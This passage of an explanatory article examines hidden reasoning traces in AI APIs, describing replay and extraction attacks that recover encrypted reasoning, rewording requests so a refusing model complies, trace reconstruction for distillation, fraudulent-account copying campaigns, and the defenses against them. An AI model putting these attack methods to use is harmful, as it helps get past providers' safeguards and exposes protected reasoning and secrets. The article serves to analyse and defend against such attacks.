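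The model check mainly stops reasoning from moving to models with weaker safeguards. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1. But every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8 and earlier Opus models, and the account check does not cover those blocks, so secrets in old published sessions still depend on Anthropic's other defenses.

Preserved thinking causes the most trouble for programs that modify a conversation while it is in progress. Many agents compact their history, replacing old messages with a summary to fit a long task within the model's input limit. Others insert reminders into earlier text or change the available tools. Any of these changes, if made before a reasoning block, can now make the next call fail.

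A developer can avoid the error by letting the API drop the affected blocks. The model then continues without that reasoning and may have to repeat some of the work, which can use many more output tokens. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap.

Anthropic offers two longer-term solutions, both still in beta. One compacts the conversation through Anthropic's API and keeps the most recent turns word for word. The other lets a developer add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Caching also makes calls cheaper and faster for programs that only add to a conversation, because the API can reuse text it has already processed.

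If a developer switches to a model that cannot read the old model's reasoning blocks, the API ignores them for that call. The old model can use them again when the conversation returns to it. The developer only has to keep sending the full history.

Anthropic tells developers who remove a secret from the history to also delete every thinking block after the secret's first appearance, because the model may have repeated it in its reasoning. This would prevent the kind of leak that Panfilov and colleagues found in cleaned-up sessions, but the model loses all the reasoning in those blocks.

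### Other repairs and a later attack

The changes OpenAI and Google made are less clear. Panfilov and colleagues report that all three companies acknowledged the problem and that the original attack had stopped working by August 2026. They mention one fix that makes a block valid only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it, but they don't say which companies adopted it. OpenAI's API now drops reasoning from other organizations, which protects published sessions but does not by itself stop a customer from moving blocks between conversations.

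Li, W and colleagues (2026) reported in *Feyospace-v1* in September that, after new defenses on August 21, they could still recover 67% of traces shorter than 4,096 tokens and 39% of longer ones. On Fable 5.1, however, they succeeded only from a few previously registered accounts.

### The model must still read its own reasoning

Even with context binding, a customer must be able to continue the original conversation with the original model, which then reads its earlier reasoning. The customer can ask the model to repeat that reasoning, so secrecy also depends on the model refusing. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden", however good the encryption is.

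Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoCoT*, extracted hidden reasoning directly from the model that produced it. In their main test on open models, where they could check the results against the true traces, the near-verbatim success rate reached 66.4%. On five proprietary models, many of the extracted traces were close in length to the hidden reasoning.

Refusal is a less dependable protection than encryption. Decrypting a block without the key is practically impossible, even with repeated attempts, but a model that refuses a request may comply if it is reworded. Panfilov and colleagues recommend training models to refuse requests to copy out their reasoning, even when the block is valid and the request looks innocent. This training has to include the cheaper models, which were the weak point in the original attack. It also has to avoid making models refuse to explain their answers, which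 a developer may reasonably ask for, even though a good explanation will repeat some of the hidden reasoning.

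## Whether hiding the reasoning prevents copying

Even if nobody could recover a hidden trace, a competitor could still train a model on the API's answers and the reasoning summaries it often provides. Hiding the trace prevents copying only if a model would learn much more from the trace than from the answers and summaries, and if the competitor cannot make a good substitute for the trace.

### What a trace teaches

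In distillation, the original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *q* is the question, *t*ᵢ is the teacher's *i*-th token, and *p* is the student's probability for that token, given the question and the earlier tokens.

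Suppose the question is 17 × 24. If the teacher writes only "408", the student learns that these digits follow this question, but not how to work them out. If the teacher writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", each step is easy to predict from the ones before it, and the student can use the same method for 17 × 26. Panfilov and colleagues explain that a trace lets the student imitate how the teacher broke the problem down, instead of having to infer it from the answer.

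The difference is usually smaller than in this example, because a model's visible answer to a mathematics problem often includes a worked solution. The trace adds what the solution leaves out, such as checks and failed attempts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes traces as a prime target for copying. It adds that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

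### Rebuilding traces from answers and summaries

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a model's reasoning could be copied without access to its real traces. They trained a model to write a long trace that fits a given question, answer and summary, using examples from DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. They then used the trained model to reconstruct traces from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 questions, and trained student models on the results. The reconstructions had to be useful for training the students, but they did not have to match GPT-5.4 mini's actual reasoning.

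One student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table shows its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
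| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers alone | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training a student model on reconstructed traces raised its MATH500 score from 71.2% to 76.0%. Training it on answers alone lowered the score to 68.4%, so the 7.6-point gap between the two methods overstates the benefit of the traces.

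A copier could also have trained on R1's traces without using OpenAI's API. Training on the reconstructed traces instead gave a score 3.8 points higher on MATH500 and no higher on JEEBench. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on both benchmarks, so a model trained on the reconstructed traces may have had little to learn that it could not have learned from R1's.

Providers worry more about a copier whose own models are much weaker than the teacher. Zhang and colleagues approximated this case by replacing R1 with a version with 1.5 billion parameters. The reconstructed traces raised the student's JEEBench score by only 3.3 points, to 31.6%, while the small model's own traces lowered it to 19.7%.

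They also tried the method on R1, where they could compare reconstructed traces with real ones. With the small model's help, the reconstructions were almost as good as the real traces on MATH500 (71.8% against 72.2%). On JEEBench, which is harder, a copier without the real traces did worse (36.3% against 43.7%).

The method did not help with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, training on traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini left the Qwen student's score unchanged at 28.9% and lowered a Llama student's score from 13.1% to 10.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reconstructed reasoning was too similar to mathematical reasoning.

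The 10,000 answers and summaries used in the attack cost only $173. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of questions from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the Qwen student's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%.

### Further training narrows the gap

Zhang and colleagues tested their student models immediately after distillation, but developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts problems with known answers many times, and the attempts that succeed become more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a capable copier would also use reinforcement learning, so a defense that looks effective right after distillation may not last.

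The first experiment used only open models, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. One model summarized the teacher's traces, and another small model, with no special training for the task, expanded the summaries back into full-length traces. One copy of the student trained on the original traces and another on the reconstructions. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

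| Training | MATH500 | Minerva Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.8% | 17.3% | 40.7% |
| Full traces | 12.4% | 13.7% | 33.4% |
| Reconstructed traces | 10.4% | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 19.4% | 23.6% | 48.7% |
| Reconstructed traces, then reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 22.5% | 36.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces scored higher than the one trained on reconstructed traces on all three mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards, the student trained on reconstructed traces was slightly ahead on MATH500 and slightly behind on Minerva Math. The difference on MATH500 is eight problems out of 500, too few to show that either student was better. Both scored higher than the student trained only with reinforcement learning, so both had learned something useful from the teacher.

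GSM8K, which has easier problems, was an exception. On it, the student trained on reconstructed traces stayed 12 points behind the one trained on full traces and did worse than with reinforcement learning alone. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on harder problems closed this gap, but the student trained on full traces then led by 1.8 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on Minerva Math.

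Training the student on traces that the expanding model wrote without seeing the summaries gave no improvement over reinforcement learning alone on the hard problems. Training directly on the summaries did not help either, so the student needed both the information in the summaries and the longer form of the traces.

Javaheri and colleagues then reconstructed traces from the answers and summaries that the APIs return for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. To get full traces for comparison, they used a variant of the replay attack, which still worked on the Claude and GPT models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Training on the full Claude traces gave a MATH500 score of 12.0%, which rose to 18.6% after reinforcement learning. For GPT-5 mini, the scores were 12.4% and 17.2%. After reinforcement learning, the reconstructed traces gave similar results to the full ones. The researchers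 could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the attack.

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap because it rewards correct answers, however the student reaches them. It has nothing to reward if the student never solves a problem, but an occasional success is enough. A student that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.98¹²⁸). The student may learn a method badly from a reconstructed trace, but if it sometimes applies the method correctly, reinforcement learning can make it do so reliably.

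Other measurements by Javaheri and colleagues support this explanation. Reinforcement learning usually improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, but distillation did more to increase how many problems a student model could solve at least once in many attempts. Using both methods together gave the best results.

Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and only student models with up to 3 billion parameters, because they did not have the computing power to run reinforcement learning on larger ones. The main result also depends on one student. Qwen2.5 students reached the same scores whether or not they had gone through distillation first, and two other small models were too weak for the method to work.

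Javaheri and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on larger models and on agents, whose summaries and intermediate messages also reveal a lot. This is plausible, but a larger student model might learn things from a full trace that a small one cannot, and a reconstructed trace would then be a worse substitute.

### Reported copying campaigns

Companies accused of copying have not waited for a way to read the hidden traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

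- **DeepSeek** had over 150,000 exchanges. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, so Claude itself produced the substitute traces. Others had Claude grade answers, which can guide reinforcement learning without any traces.
- **Moonshot AI**, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges, mainly about agents, coding and computer vision. It later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
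- **MiniMax** had over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and the use of tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic does not describe it trying to obtain reasoning traces. Visible outputs were apparently valuable enough to collect in bulk. But hiding the traces did at least create extra work for Moonshot, which tried to reconstruct them.

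Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further attacks by seven Chinese labs. Some bought transcripts from resellers, including services that give customers unauthorized access to Claude and save their conversations without telling them. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the results. As Anthropic improved its defenses, the labs developed new ways to obtain Claude's reasoning.

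The same month, three US security agencies called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop. These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government. They give a good idea of the scale of the alleged copying, but not of how much it improved the resulting models or how much more the companies could have gained from readable traces.

### Claude's reasoning and Kimi K3

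Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of copying in the models. They took reasoning traces they had recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and inserted the first 1% of each at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning on the same problem. Kimi K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and its whole answer freely.

The experiment used 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic benchmark, and measured the overlap in short word sequences between Kimi K3's answers and the opening of Claude's answers. On science and mathematics problems, the overlap rose from 0.160 without the inserted text to 0.305 with it. On other problems, it rose from 0.203 to 0.289. The overlap increased on 29 of the 30 problems.

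Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change when given the same fragments of Claude's reasoning. Giving Kimi K3 fragments of Inkling's reasoning did not move its answers significantly toward Inkling's. Kimi K3 therefore seems to respond unusually strongly to Claude's reasoning, rather than to any text placed at the start of its own reasoning.

Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's traces, or Kimi K3 may have learned Claude's style from visible answers, including ones that other people had published online. Panfilov and colleagues state that their analysis cannot establish distillation. They used few problems, their recovered traces may contain errors, and they did not control how the models were run. Even proof of distillation would not show whether Moonshot had used real traces, reconstructed ones or only answers.

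### What hiding the traces may still achieve

Providers' best reply is that hiding reasoning can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop copying completely, because it may make copying more expensive and the copies worse, especially for the largest models. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House claimed that copied models sell for less than the originals but do not match their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That shortfall could have many causes, and hidden reasoning may be only a small one.

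Hiding the traces can also make other defenses more effective. If every response included its full reasoning, a copier could collect traces by asking ordinary questions. When the reasoning is hidden, a copier might ask Claude to write it out, an unusual request that Anthropic has built classifiers to detect. Anthropic can then ban the account, and its account check on reasoning blocks makes the ban harder to get around.

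This works less well against reconstruction, which needs only normal answers and summaries. A provider would have to notice a suspicious pattern across many requests that the copier spreads over thousands of accounts. Javaheri and colleagues consider such detection the most promising defense, but believe providers currently detect most campaigns only after the fact. Blocking a whole subject can also work. They cite a case in which Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated an attempt to copy its skills in that field.

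Providers could also withhold summaries. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this removed most of the benefit on MATH500 but little of it on JEEBench. It would also deprive honest customers of the only readable account of the reasoning. Another option is to alter the teacher's text to make it harder to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at settings that reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10% or more. Reinforcement learning undid the damage to one student, but another still scored 22.3% on average, compared with 27.9% after training on unaltered text.

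Researchers have measured how much worse a small student model does without the real traces, which is only part of the providers' case. The loss ranged from almost nothing to several points, and reinforcement learning removed much of it. These experiments do not show how large the loss would be for a frontier model, or how much account bans and detection add to a copier's costs. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic has tested defenses by training its own students, but without reinforcement learning afterwards. The providers could test large student models themselves, since they have the real traces and enough computing power to train such models with and without them.
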